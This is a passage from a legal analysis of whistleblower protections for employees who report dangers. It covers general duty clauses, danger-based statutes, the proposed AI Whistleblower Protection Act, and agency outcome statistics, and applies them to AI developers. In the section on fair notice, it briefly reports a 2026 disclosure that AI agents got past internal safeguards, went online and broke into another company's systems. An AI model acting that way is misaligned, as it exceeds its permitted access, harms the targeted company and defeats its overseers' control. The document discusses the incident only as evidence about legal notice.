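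SeaWorld argued that close contact with the whales was not a recognized hazard because its training program controlled the risk. The court disagreed, largely because of SeaWorld's own records. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991, and SeaWorld had special rules to keep people away from him. Its incident reports described whales that ignored emergency signals or attacked without any of the warning signs trainers had learned to look for.

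A hazard can therefore count as recognized because one employer knows about it, even if no industry code mentions it. The hazard does not have to be visible. In 1974, another federal appeals court upheld a citation against a metal refiner over lead in the air, which investigators had measured with monitoring equipment. This definition helps employees who work with new technology, since their employer may be the only organization that has measured the danger.

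Employees can help make a hazard recognized by reporting it. In a case before OSHRC (1980), a judge found that Armstrong, a manufacturer, had recognized the danger of a switch on a paper machine because it had replaced the switch after a safety suggestion. But the first person to report a new hazard is in a weaker position than the second. If nobody in the industry knew of the danger before she reported it, her employer has not yet ignored a hazard it recognizes. Her claim that it is breaking the law becomes stronger once managers have understood the warning and done nothing.

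SeaWorld complained that the government was using its safety program as evidence against it. The complaint has some merit, because a company that never writes incident reports leaves less proof of what it knew. The court answered that SeaWorld's records showed not only caution but also that the company knew its precautions were not enough.

A precaution is feasible if it is "economically and technologically capable of being done". SeaWorld could hardly deny that precautions were feasible, since after Brancheau's death it had kept trainers behind barriers or at a distance from Tilikum and stopped letting them swim with any of its killer whales. The D.C. Circuit distinguished *Pelron*, a 1986 case in which an administrative law judge had defined the hazard as the mere possibility that a dangerous chemical would accumulate. The commission found that nobody could rule out that possibility, so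 the only remedy would have been to close the plant. An employee who wants to report a breach of the general duty therefore has a stronger case if she can name a precaution that would reduce the danger and still let the business operate.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the court, dissented in *SeaWorld*, questioning whether the government should decide that a risk is too great for willing participants in sports and entertainment. In July 2025 the Labor Department proposed a rule that would adopt much of his view. The federal clause would no longer cover hazards that are inseparable from certain performance jobs, such as professional sports, live entertainment and animal shows. The proposal cannot narrow OSHA's enforcement unless the department makes it final, and even then it would not affect most industries. But under such a rule, a trainer who warned that a show was too dangerous to perform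 at all could no longer rely on the federal clause, though in California she could still rely on section 6400.

### Duties that protect the public

Sections 5(a)(1) and 6400 require employers to protect their employees. If the heater company sold the heaters instead of using them in its warehouse, the same seal could kill its customers, but neither section would apply. The Labor Department's regulations on section 11(c) also exclude complaints that concern only the health and safety of the general public.

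The employee whose company released an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon has the same problem. An epidemic might kill her colleagues along with everyone else, but the danger would not come from their working conditions.

Congress created a general duty to protect the public when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Section 112(r)(1) applies to companies that produce, process, handle or store extremely hazardous substances. They must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimize the consequences of any release. The duty applies "in the same manner and to the same extent" as the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that are subject to detailed accident-prevention rules, but the general duty also covers unlisted substances that are extremely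 hazardous. An engineer can therefore report a corroded tank of an unlisted toxic gas that threatens the houses next to the plant as a possible violation of this duty.

The whistleblower clause in the Clean Air Act resembles the one in the original nuclear statute, including its catch-all. The Labor Department applies it to complaints made to employers, but the Fifth Circuit rejected that reading of the same words in Charles Atchison's case. The employee also has only 30 days to file a complaint under the Act. In California, the engineer could avoid both problems by suing under section 1102.5(b).

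Britain has a much wider duty. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to run its business so that, "so far as is reasonably practicable", it does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety. Breaching this duty is a crime. An employer that says it could not reasonably have done more has to prove it, whereas in the United States OSHA has to prove that a feasible precaution existed.

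British prosecutors have used section 3 against very different hazards. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction of the Science Museum in London over dangerous bacteria in its air-conditioning system. The prosecution had to show only that the museum had exposed the public to a risk, not that anybody had inhaled the bacteria. In 2007 a jury convicted London's police force over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. An AI company with British employees owes the same duty. The duty would be harder to apply if a criminal misused the company's model, since the company might argue that the criminal created the risk.

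### The duty of care in California's vetoed AI bill

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed a general duty on developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also could not have released a model that posed such a risk.

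If SB 1047 had become law, the employee in the biological-weapon example would have had an anchor rule for a claim under section 1102.5(b). She could have reported that the company was breaking the statute by releasing a model whose safeguards had failed a simple attack. She would not have needed to show that anyone had tried to build a weapon. The company could have replied that it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level, but she would have needed only a reasonable belief that it had not.

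An employee would also have been protected before the state could fine the company. SB 1047 allowed civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Section 1102.5(b) requires a violation but not a penalty, so she could have reported inadequate safeguards earlier. The bill would not have helped her report smaller harms, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice to individual patients, or problems with models below its size threshold.

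### The duty of care under discussion in the Senate

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. In the version described in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products.

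A federal duty of care could support a claim under section 1102.5(b) even if Congress added no whistleblower clause. This could matter because, in a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other organizations asked for binding safety standards and independent audits as a minimum, but listed whistleblower protection among the other measures that deserved attention.

A duty of care would give employees a violation to report when a company finds a dangerous behavior and does nothing about it. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public, so an employee who objects to the silence may have no disclosure rule to cite. Under the proposed duty, she could report the missing safeguard. If the company also misled the commerce secretary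 about its precautions, she might have a second, much simpler violation to report.

Some of the most serious concerns would still be hard to fit under a general duty. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said in September that he had resigned partly because the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A duty to take reasonable precautions covers an employee who says that a company skipped one, but it is less useful to someone who thinks no precaution would be enough, because the only remedy would be to stop building the models. *Pelron* suggests that courts might not accept building them as a breach of a general duty, although the power to block releases could lead courts to read the new law differently.

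The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, so employees could lose state safety rules they might otherwise cite. Section 1102.5 is a general employment statute and would probably survive, but as the aviation cases show, companies could argue that federal law displaces some claims under it.

The negotiations had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote on the bill would have to wait until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). President Trump had already suggested he saw no need for new rules.

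Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Trump America AI Act, that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. "Foreseeable harm" could include the dangerous medical advice that SB 1047 left out. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted federal experts to write measurable standards and independent auditors to check each covered model before its release, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Under her plan, an employee who knew a company had released a model without an audit could report the release without judging whether the model was safe.

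### Whether employers have fair notice

A company may not learn what a general duty required until an agency or a court decides that the company did too little. SeaWorld argued that this made the workplace clause unconstitutionally vague. The D.C. Circuit replied that courts avoid the problem by limiting the clause to preventable hazards, or by applying it only when a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known the precaution was required. SeaWorld had used similar precautions after earlier incidents, so it could have anticipated that OSHA would require them.

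This answer works well for a company with a long record of incidents. AI developers have a shorter record and fewer settled practices, and Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable" under the Senate proposal. Developers do have notice of some hazards. In July 2026, as Merken and Scarcella report, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got past its internal safeguards, gone online and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. After that, a developer could not easily claim to be unaware that agents can escape their controls, but it could still plausibly say that it did not know which safeguards the law required.

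The objection is weaker when the employer is accused of retaliation. A company may be fined under a general duty for failing to take a precaution that no rule specified. But to avoid a retaliation claim, it only has to refrain from punishing the employee who raised the hazard, which it can do without knowing exactly what the duty requires. A broad duty still makes it harder for managers to tell a protected warning from an ordinary disagreement about engineering, so they may hesitate to dismiss a poor engineer who often raises safety concerns.

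## Laws that protect reports of danger without any breach of law

Danger-based statutes protect an employee who warns of a hazard even if the hazard is legal, so the employee does not have to identify a rule that it breaks. The danger must still be serious enough to meet the statute's threshold. General duties, by contrast, protect whistleblowers by making hazards illegal.

The employee who found that a plastic seal leaks in freezing weather had no anchor rule once the company sold its heaters instead of using them in its own warehouse. Under a danger-based statute, she would need evidence of how often the seal failed in her tests, how cold it had to be, and what a leak could do in a customer's house. The company would argue that leaks were too rare or too minor to qualify as a danger, since showing that every heater had passed the required test would not defeat her claim.

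Legislators have worded the threshold in several ways.

| Statute | Danger it covers | Belief the employee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal employees) | "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | Reasonable |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" | Good faith |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 (since 2022) | "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | Reasonable |
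| Federal Railroad Safety Act | "a hazardous safety or security condition" | Good faith |
| Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43B (Britain) | Past, present or likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual" | Reasonable |

All five laws also protect reports of lawbreaking, so an employee can rely on either the danger or the violation, whichever is easier to show. Illinois protected only reports of lawbreaking until an amendment took effect in January 2025. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that AI whistleblower laws use the "substantial and specific" threshold and also cover danger to national security.

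The railroad statute has the lowest threshold for protecting a report. It does not require the hazard to be substantial, and the Second Circuit held in *Ziparo* that the employee's belief only has to be sincere. Ziparo, a conductor, had complained that pressure from supervisors to falsify records was distracting workers. A mistaken refusal to work disrupts a railroad more than a mistaken report, since it can stop a train, and the threshold for protecting refusals is much higher. The employee must face what a reasonable person would consider an imminent danger of death or serious injury, with no time to remove it in another way.

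Britain's section 43B covers danger to a single person, though the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The section's use of the word "likely" may exclude some reports of improbable accidents. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a British appeal tribunal read the same word, in a neighboring clause about breaches of legal obligations, to mean more probable than not. On that reading, a worker who sees a 5% chance of a fatal explosion might fail to show that one is likely. The worker could reply that people exposed to that chance are already in danger, whether or not the explosion happens. This seems the better reading of a clause about endangering people, and it resembles the view of risk that British judges took when they upheld the Science Museum's conviction under a different statute.

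### How judges decided whether a police chief had reported a danger

Teresa Chambers brought the leading American case on "substantial and specific" danger. She became chief of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parkland and parkways, in February 2002. In December 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that the force did not have enough officers. She said accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department removed her in July 2004. Her claim under the Whistleblower Protection Act relied on the danger category, not on a breach of any staffing rule.

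The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, at first treated Chambers's warning as a disagreement about policy. Under that test, the law would have protected her only if reasonable people could not have defended the government's choice. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, ruled that this was the wrong test for a report of danger and sent the case back to the board.

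That part of the ruling helps engineers, because a company can present their warnings as one side of a professional disagreement. A warning can qualify under the danger category even if the company had sensible reasons for its decision. In this case, the parkway could have been dangerous even if spending police money elsewhere was defensible.

The court used three factors to measure danger. Two of them, how likely the harm is and how soon it may occur, help show whether a danger is specific. The court would not protect a warning of harm that could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions". The third factor, the nature of the harm, helps show whether the danger is substantial.

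Even with these factors, the board's members could not agree whether the law protected Chambers, according to Gilbert Employment Law's *MSPB Upholds Former Park Police Chief’s Removal*, and her removal stood. The Federal Circuit resolved the disagreement in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), reversing the charge based on her public remarks about safety. All three factors favored protecting her warning about the parkway, because accidents were already increasing on a particular road and road accidents can kill.

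The court upheld a separate charge that Chambers had revealed the department's budget deliberations in the same interview, FEDweek reported. The amount of money an agency has requested does not by itself show that anybody is in danger. If employees mix a safety warning with other confidential information, the statute may therefore protect only part of what they said.

Chambers eventually won because the department could not prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed her for the remaining charges alone. In January 2011, seven years after the interview, the board ordered the department to reinstate her within 20 days and pay her what it owed, with interest and legal costs, according to JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011).

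The three factors are easier to apply to accidents that have already begun to happen than to a disaster that is improbable but enormous. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths is 1,000 deaths on average, far more than a few extra collisions on a parkway would cause, but a judge could still call the disaster improbable. The Federal Circuit gave no formula for weighing a small probability against a terrible outcome.

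Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that American courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. *Chambers* supports this, but it also suggests that employees need something concrete to point to. The employee whose tests showed that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon can point to a named capability, a known weakness in the safeguards and a release date. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade describes a far worse harm, but it would be much harder to tie to a particular system or decision.

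### What New York changed in 2022

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law used to protect employees who reported a breach of a law, rule or regulation only if the breach also created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The section did not protect employees who reported a danger that broke no law. It also did not protect those who reported ordinary financial fraud, although it made an exception for health care fraud.

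The violation also had to be real. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), a former employee said the company had fired him for reporting that workers might have received hazardous doses of radiation. New York's highest court ruled that his reasonable belief in a violation did not protect him, because he had not proved that anybody had broken a law or regulation.

Since January 2022, section 740 has protected private-sector employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activity is illegal or that it poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. Bordell could now argue that he reasonably believed the doses broke radiation rules, even if they later turned out to be within the limits. He could also argue that the doses were dangerous whether or not they were legal, but this argument is weaker because most of the danger was to the company's own workers and the section still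 refers to *public* health or safety. The Illinois statute avoids this difficulty by naming employees.

A statute worded like New York's would also have given a better argument to James Carter, the Californian teacher who reported a football coach for recommending creatine. He would not have needed a law about supplements, but he would have needed some basis for believing that creatine was dangerous. That would have made evidence about creatine's safety more important, and neither side had offered any at his trial.

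The AI employee with the biological-weapon test results is in a stronger position. In New York, Section 740 of the Labor Law could protect her if she reported them to a supervisor or a public body, even if the release broke no law. She would generally have to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to the government, unless she reasonably believed there was an imminent and serious danger to the public. Section 740 does not protect reports to journalists.

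### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill, S.1792, that would protect AI workers nationwide when they report dangers, even if no law has been broken. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version, H.R.3460.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. A violation is any breach of federal law connected with AI, or any "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger from AI, if the danger is substantial and specific and could threaten national security or public health or safety. The term "violation" is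 misleading, because such a failure may not break any law.

The federal bill's danger clause is much wider than the one in California's SB 53, which covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that releases a model with weak safeguards even though its evaluators know the model could carry out cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. An employee's warning about the model could qualify for protection under the federal bill even if the damage stayed far below $1 billion.

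Employees could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or Congress. They would need to reasonably believe what they reported. Those who won their cases would get their jobs back, double back pay, and compensation, and no contract could waive their rights.

Employees would first have to complain to the Labor Department under AIR21's rules, which include a 90-day deadline that the bill does not appear to extend. The bill's much longer time limits are for lawsuits in federal court, which employees could bring only after waiting 180 days for the department's decision. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe those limits as six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the facts, whichever is later. But the bill does not contain the words "whichever is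 later", so a company could argue that the claim expires when either period ends.

Gitau and colleagues wrote their analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports the bill. They object mainly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which has no equivalent in the Whistleblower Protection Act. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

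The first complaint is somewhat overstated, because an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the phrase creates another problem for the first person to notice a danger. Suppose an evaluator discovers a danger, tells her manager and is fired the same day. When she made the report, the company had not yet failed to respond. A court might still protect her, but she would have an easier case if the bill simply protected reports of danger, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

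They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. The federal bill's illegality clause would not protect an employee who reports that a company has broken its duties under SB 53, although the same facts might qualify as a danger. The bill does not protect people who refuse an illegal order or help a colleague make a report.

The bill also leaves some outside testers unprotected, because it defines an employer as somebody who pays the whistleblower for work. A researcher at an independent evaluation group who tests a company's unreleased model under an unpaid partnership may therefore have no claim if the company retaliates. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone a company has given access under a written agreement. In their best-practice guide, Ganz and Koch also recommend protecting warnings that employees give as part of their ordinary duties. Otherwise a company could argue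 that a safety tester who reported a danger was only doing her job. Before 1992, some courts refused to protect internal reports that nuclear inspectors made as a required part of their work.

The remaining proposals concern remedies. The bill doesn't expressly mention company shares, which can make up about half of an engineer's pay at a leading AI company. Nor does it expressly protect foreign employees whose visas depend on their employer. It lacks California's 90-day presumption of retaliation and imposes no fines. It would stop a company from using a nondisclosure agreement against somebody who has made a protected report, but it would not ban agreements that scare people into silence. Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to protect an employee's position during a case. AIR21's procedure already partly allows this, because the Labor Department can order preliminary reinstatement,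 though only after an investigation.

Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* describes both versions as pending. The Senate version went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 groups sent the committee's chairman a letter of support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes one first.

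In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats that bill as must-pass. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A separate draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), combines whistleblower protection with transparency rules and outside audits for frontier AI.

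### Whether employees would have to do the work of regulators

Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who has represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, supports protecting people who report AI dangers but objects to relying on them instead of regulation. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025), she argues that this would leave individual employees to confront companies that have invested more than $100 billion in building AI quickly. She also worries that passing a whistleblower law could reduce the pressure on Congress to regulate AI.

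Bullock and Arnold reply that governments need information from insiders however much they regulate. The SEC, for example, has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, although securities trading already has detailed rules. Audits and mandatory testing could also supply information about AI, but in 2025 Bullock and Arnold saw little chance that Congress would soon require either. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin likewise argues that whistleblower laws help fill the gap when regulation falls behind an industry. She notes that whistleblowers' tips accounted for around 70% of the money the Justice Department recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023.

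These figures are good evidence that tips help an agency that has laws to enforce, but weaker evidence that tips can make up for missing laws. The SEC can investigate a credible report of fraud and punish the company, while an official who receives a credible report of a lawful danger may only be able to pass it on. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that an agency with the power to act matters as much as the protection.

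A warning can be worth protecting even if no agency can act on it. Managers may fix a problem once they understand it, and members of Congress can hold hearings or write a law. Protecting reports of danger also helps legislators learn which rules are missing, because a legality-based statute discourages the reports that would reveal those gaps. Alexander's objection still partly holds, though, because a danger-based statute forbids a company to punish an employee for a warning but doesn't require the company to act on it.

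As a partial remedy, Luskin proposes protecting reports that a company has broken its internal safety procedures. This would help employees who know that a company skipped a test but can't say how dangerous that was. It would also give companies an incentive to write weak procedures or none, the same incentive that Bullock and Arnold identified in California's draft proposal.

### Speculative warnings and trade secrets

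Employers have reason to fear that a whistleblower law that doesn't require a breach of law would protect almost any complaint about AI. Bullock and Arnold answer that the bill covers only substantial and specific dangers, so it will probably not protect employees who report fears of highly speculative future harms, "for better or worse". That qualification is sensible, because the limit could also exclude an employee who has noticed the early signs of a catastrophe but cannot yet say when or how it would happen.

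They also argue that the bill would burden companies very little, because it would not require them to test anything or delay a release. But managers would find it as hard to tell which complaints the law protects as they would under a general duty. A cautious company would treat a complaint as protected when in doubt, and keep good records of any unrelated problems with the employee's performance.

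Trade secrets are a stronger objection. A report about a dangerous model may contain valuable details of how the company built it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an overly broad law could let companies obtain competitors' secrets by hiring their employees. Such a law could also help criminals or foreign governments if it protected the publication of details about dangerous capabilities. The institute suggests that legislators could limit protection to reports made to a designated government office that can handle such information securely. The bill excludes reports to journalists, watchdog groups and the public, but it does not go as far as the institute suggests.

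Trade-secret law could cost some employees the AI bill's protection. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only "for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Someone who reports a lawful danger may not qualify. The bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that it doesn't protect an employee who unlawfully revealed trade secrets. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger.

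Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect some public disclosures, for example when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. They call this unprecedented in the United States. That may be right for private companies, but Chambers gave her protected warning to a newspaper. Her case is a limited precedent, because people could learn about the accidents on the parkway without learning how to cause one. An employee who publishes details of how a model helps with biological weapons might spread the danger she wants to stop. A law could protect her for telling the public that the company ignored a failed safety test, while requiring her to give the technical details only to the government.

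## What happens to whistleblowers in heavily regulated industries

An employee can make a legally protected report and still lose the job permanently. Whether the employee keeps the job or gets compensation also depends on proving why the employer acted and on having the time and money to finish the case. Jones, the charter pilot, and Hukman, the airline customer service agent, both made reports that AIR21 protected. Jones won back pay, but Hukman lost nearly all of her claim.

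Detailed safety rules mainly help whistleblowers show that the law covers their complaints. If coverage were the main obstacle, employees in aviation and nuclear power should do noticeably better than people who complain under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, who have to connect what they saw to fraud. The Labor Department handles complaints under the aviation, nuclear and Sarbanes-Oxley statutes and applies essentially the same test of causation to each, so its records allow a rough comparison.

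### How the Labor Department decided complaints from 2018 to 2023

As of May 2026, OSHA's statistics page ran through fiscal 2023, which ended in September 2023. That year, OSHA decided 66 aviation complaints and found merit in two, and it decided 16 nuclear complaints and found merit in none. A single year has too few cases for comparison, so the table combines six years of OSHA figures. Each percentage is a share of all determinations under that statute.

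| Outcome, fiscal 2018–2023 | Aviation (AIR21) | Nuclear (section 211) | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found to have merit | 13 (2.7%) | 2 (1.3%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 81 (16.7%) | 43 (27.0%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Dismissed | 330 (68.2%) | 91 (57.2%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Withdrawn | 60 (12.4%) | 17 (10.7%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Taken to federal court before a decision | 0 | 6 (3.8%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| All determinations | 484 | 159 | 803 |

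These numbers give at least three different "win rates" for aviation. Merit findings make up 2.7% of all determinations. If only merit findings and dismissals are counted, the rate is 13 out of 343, or 3.8%. In its tables, OSHA counts both merit findings and settlements as positive outcomes for the employee, which gives 94 out of 484, or 19.4%.

On that last measure, aviation employees did slightly worse than Sarbanes-Oxley employees, who had a positive outcome in 20.5% of determinations. Nuclear employees did better, at 28.3%, but almost all of their lead came from the first two years. From fiscal 2020 to 2023, their rate was 23%, against 22% under Sarbanes-Oxley. Aviation had the highest share of merit findings, but there were only 13 in six years, and Sarbanes-Oxley employees, unlike aviation employees, can take a strong case to federal court before OSHA decides it.

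Settlements make all of these rates hard to interpret. A settlement may give an employee the job back with full pay, or it may be a small payment that cost the company less than legal fees would have. If companies settle the strongest claims, the claims OSHA decides are weaker than average, and the merit rate understates how many employees had a good case. If companies also pay to get rid of weak claims, the rate of positive outcomes overstates that number. Withdrawals are just as ambiguous, because some employees give up and others find another remedy.

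The figures also record only the outcome of OSHA's investigation, and a judge can later reverse a dismissal or a merit finding. They exclude claims that employees bring in court under state law, such as Richard Green's and Wallen Lawson's.

The series may become harder to continue because the Labor Department has proposed moving all of OSHA's whistleblower work, except complaints under the workplace safety act, to the department's civil rights office. OSHA would keep 76 employees to handle those complaints, about two-thirds of its current whistleblower staff, according to JD Supra.

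### Retaliation complaints to the nuclear regulator

Nuclear employees can also complain to the NRC. The Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'* counted 687 retaliation complaints from nuclear plant employees between 2010 and 2016. The NRC investigated about a third of them and upheld none. An NRC spokeswoman replied that the agency sets a very low threshold for accepting complaints but needs much more evidence to find wrongdoing. She also said that employees and companies had settled more than a quarter of the cases before any investigation.

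Earlier numbers were also low. In 1993 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had investigated 44 of 609 retaliation complaints over about five years, and that only seven had led to enforcement.

More recent figures look similar but are incomplete. As of April 30, 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns it received in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. The *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2023* gave the same result for 2023 concerns as of April 2024. These zeros are not final success rates, because in both years most of the concerns that warranted investigation were still open, and an investigation can take a year.

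The 2024 figures show more clearly where complaints drop out. Only 41% of the retaliation concerns about reactors passed the first screen, which requires facts suggesting that the employer knew of a protected report and punished the employee at least partly because of it. By April 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had closed about a quarter of those that passed. In 83% of the closed cases, the employee had turned down or abandoned the mediation or investigation it offered. The agency offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and the parties accepted eight times.

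The NRC opened 23 retaliation investigations in fiscal 2025 and closed 25, according to its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The 23 new investigations were more than double the number in fiscal 2022 but far below the pre-pandemic average of 40 a year. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) points out that the annual report, unlike earlier ones, does not give the number of investigations that substantiated wrongdoing, so readers cannot tell how many of the 25 closed cases confirmed retaliation. None of the five investigations the annual report describes in detail concerned retaliation.

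Whether a whistleblower wins a case can also depend on which agency decides it. Chris Mikusko worked in security at the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan for 28 years. His complaints included one that a supervisor had asked an unauthorized employee to fill in for an armed guard. The plant laid him off in 2013 in what it called a restructuring, and he complained to both the Labor Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Labor Department ordered the company to give him his job back, but the NRC found his claim unsubstantiated. He later settled with the company. When the NRC later surveyed the plant, everyone who responded from the security department was afraid to raise concerns.

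The NRC's investigators and lawyers seem to have disagreed about the case of Marilyn Lingle, who measured radiation on scrap metal at the closed Zion plant in Illinois. Managers there found her too slow and began to discipline her. The investigators concluded that the managers had "greatly exaggerated" their accusations and that her retaliation complaint was valid. After a final review with its lawyers, the NRC rejected those findings and took no action against the contractor.

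### The early Sarbanes-Oxley cases

Coverage was a much more visible obstacle in the first years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Moberly examined over 700 Labor Department case files. According to The D&O Diary, these were 470 complaints made to OSHA between August 2002 and July 2005, and 236 appeals filed by June 2006. OSHA decided 361 of the complaints and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. The Employment Law Group reported that 6.5% of employees won on appeal to the department's judges.

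Moberly later told a House subcommittee that the judges had given extraordinary attention to whether each employee was the right type of whistleblower, meaning one who had reported the right kind of misconduct to the right person, worked for the right kind of company and met the 90-day deadline. He testified that over 95% of cases failed at least one of these tests as a matter of law (quoted in Fulcrum Inquiry, 2008). That percentage presumably refers only to the cases employees lost, since they won 6.5% of all cases. It also includes late complaints, so the share that failed purely on coverage must be lower. Even so, the judges can rarely have needed to decide why an employer had acted.

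The Administrative Review Board relaxed its approach to coverage in 2011, in the case about false test times in a drug trial. If coverage had been the only obstacle for employees, their success rate should have risen afterwards, but it did not, at least at OSHA. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2010), the department upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066 from the act's passage to June 2010, a success rate of 2.3%. The comparable rate for fiscal 2018 to 2023 was 1.9%.

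One explanation is that companies settle more of the good claims now that they can no longer expect to win on coverage. Another is that employees who would once have lost on coverage now lose on causation. Both may be true, and the totals don't show how much each contributes.

### John Barnett's complaint against Boeing

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years. From 2010 he was a quality manager at its 787 assembly plant in North Charleston, South Carolina. He said that workers left sharp metal slivers near the flight control wiring, that defective parts went missing without proper records, and that about a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems in one set of tests failed. He also said that his managers marked him down for putting problems in writing and blocked his attempts to transfer. Boeing denied retaliating against him.

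Barnett faced greater difficulties than finding a rule to cite. The FAA requires manufacturers to control parts that do not match the approved design. In early 2017, its inspectors found that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 such parts at the factory, and the agency ordered the company to correct the problem.

Barnett filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017 and retired that March, saying the job had damaged his health. Congress had not yet added manufacturers to the statute, so his claim depended on treating Boeing as a contractor to airlines. Because Boeing had not dismissed him, he would have to show that the company had made his working conditions bad enough to force him out in order to recover for the loss of his job.

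OSHA took about four years, instead of the required 60 days, to reject Barnett's complaint. He then asked for a hearing before a Labor Department judge. He could not move the case to federal court, so he had to wait for the department, which scheduled his hearing for June 2024.

He died that March, aged 62, in Charleston, where he had been giving evidence for the case. The police concluded that he had taken his own life. His family sued Boeing in 2025, alleging that years of harassment had led to his death, and the company settled within months.

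No judge ever decided whether Boeing had retaliated against Barnett. Most AIR21 cases are shorter and end far less terribly, so his is not typical. But it shows that strong evidence of a safety violation may do little to help the person who reported it. Within months of his complaint, the FAA confirmed part of what Barnett had said, but more than seven years after the complaint he was still trying to prove that Boeing had retaliated against him.

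### How an employee proves that the report was the reason

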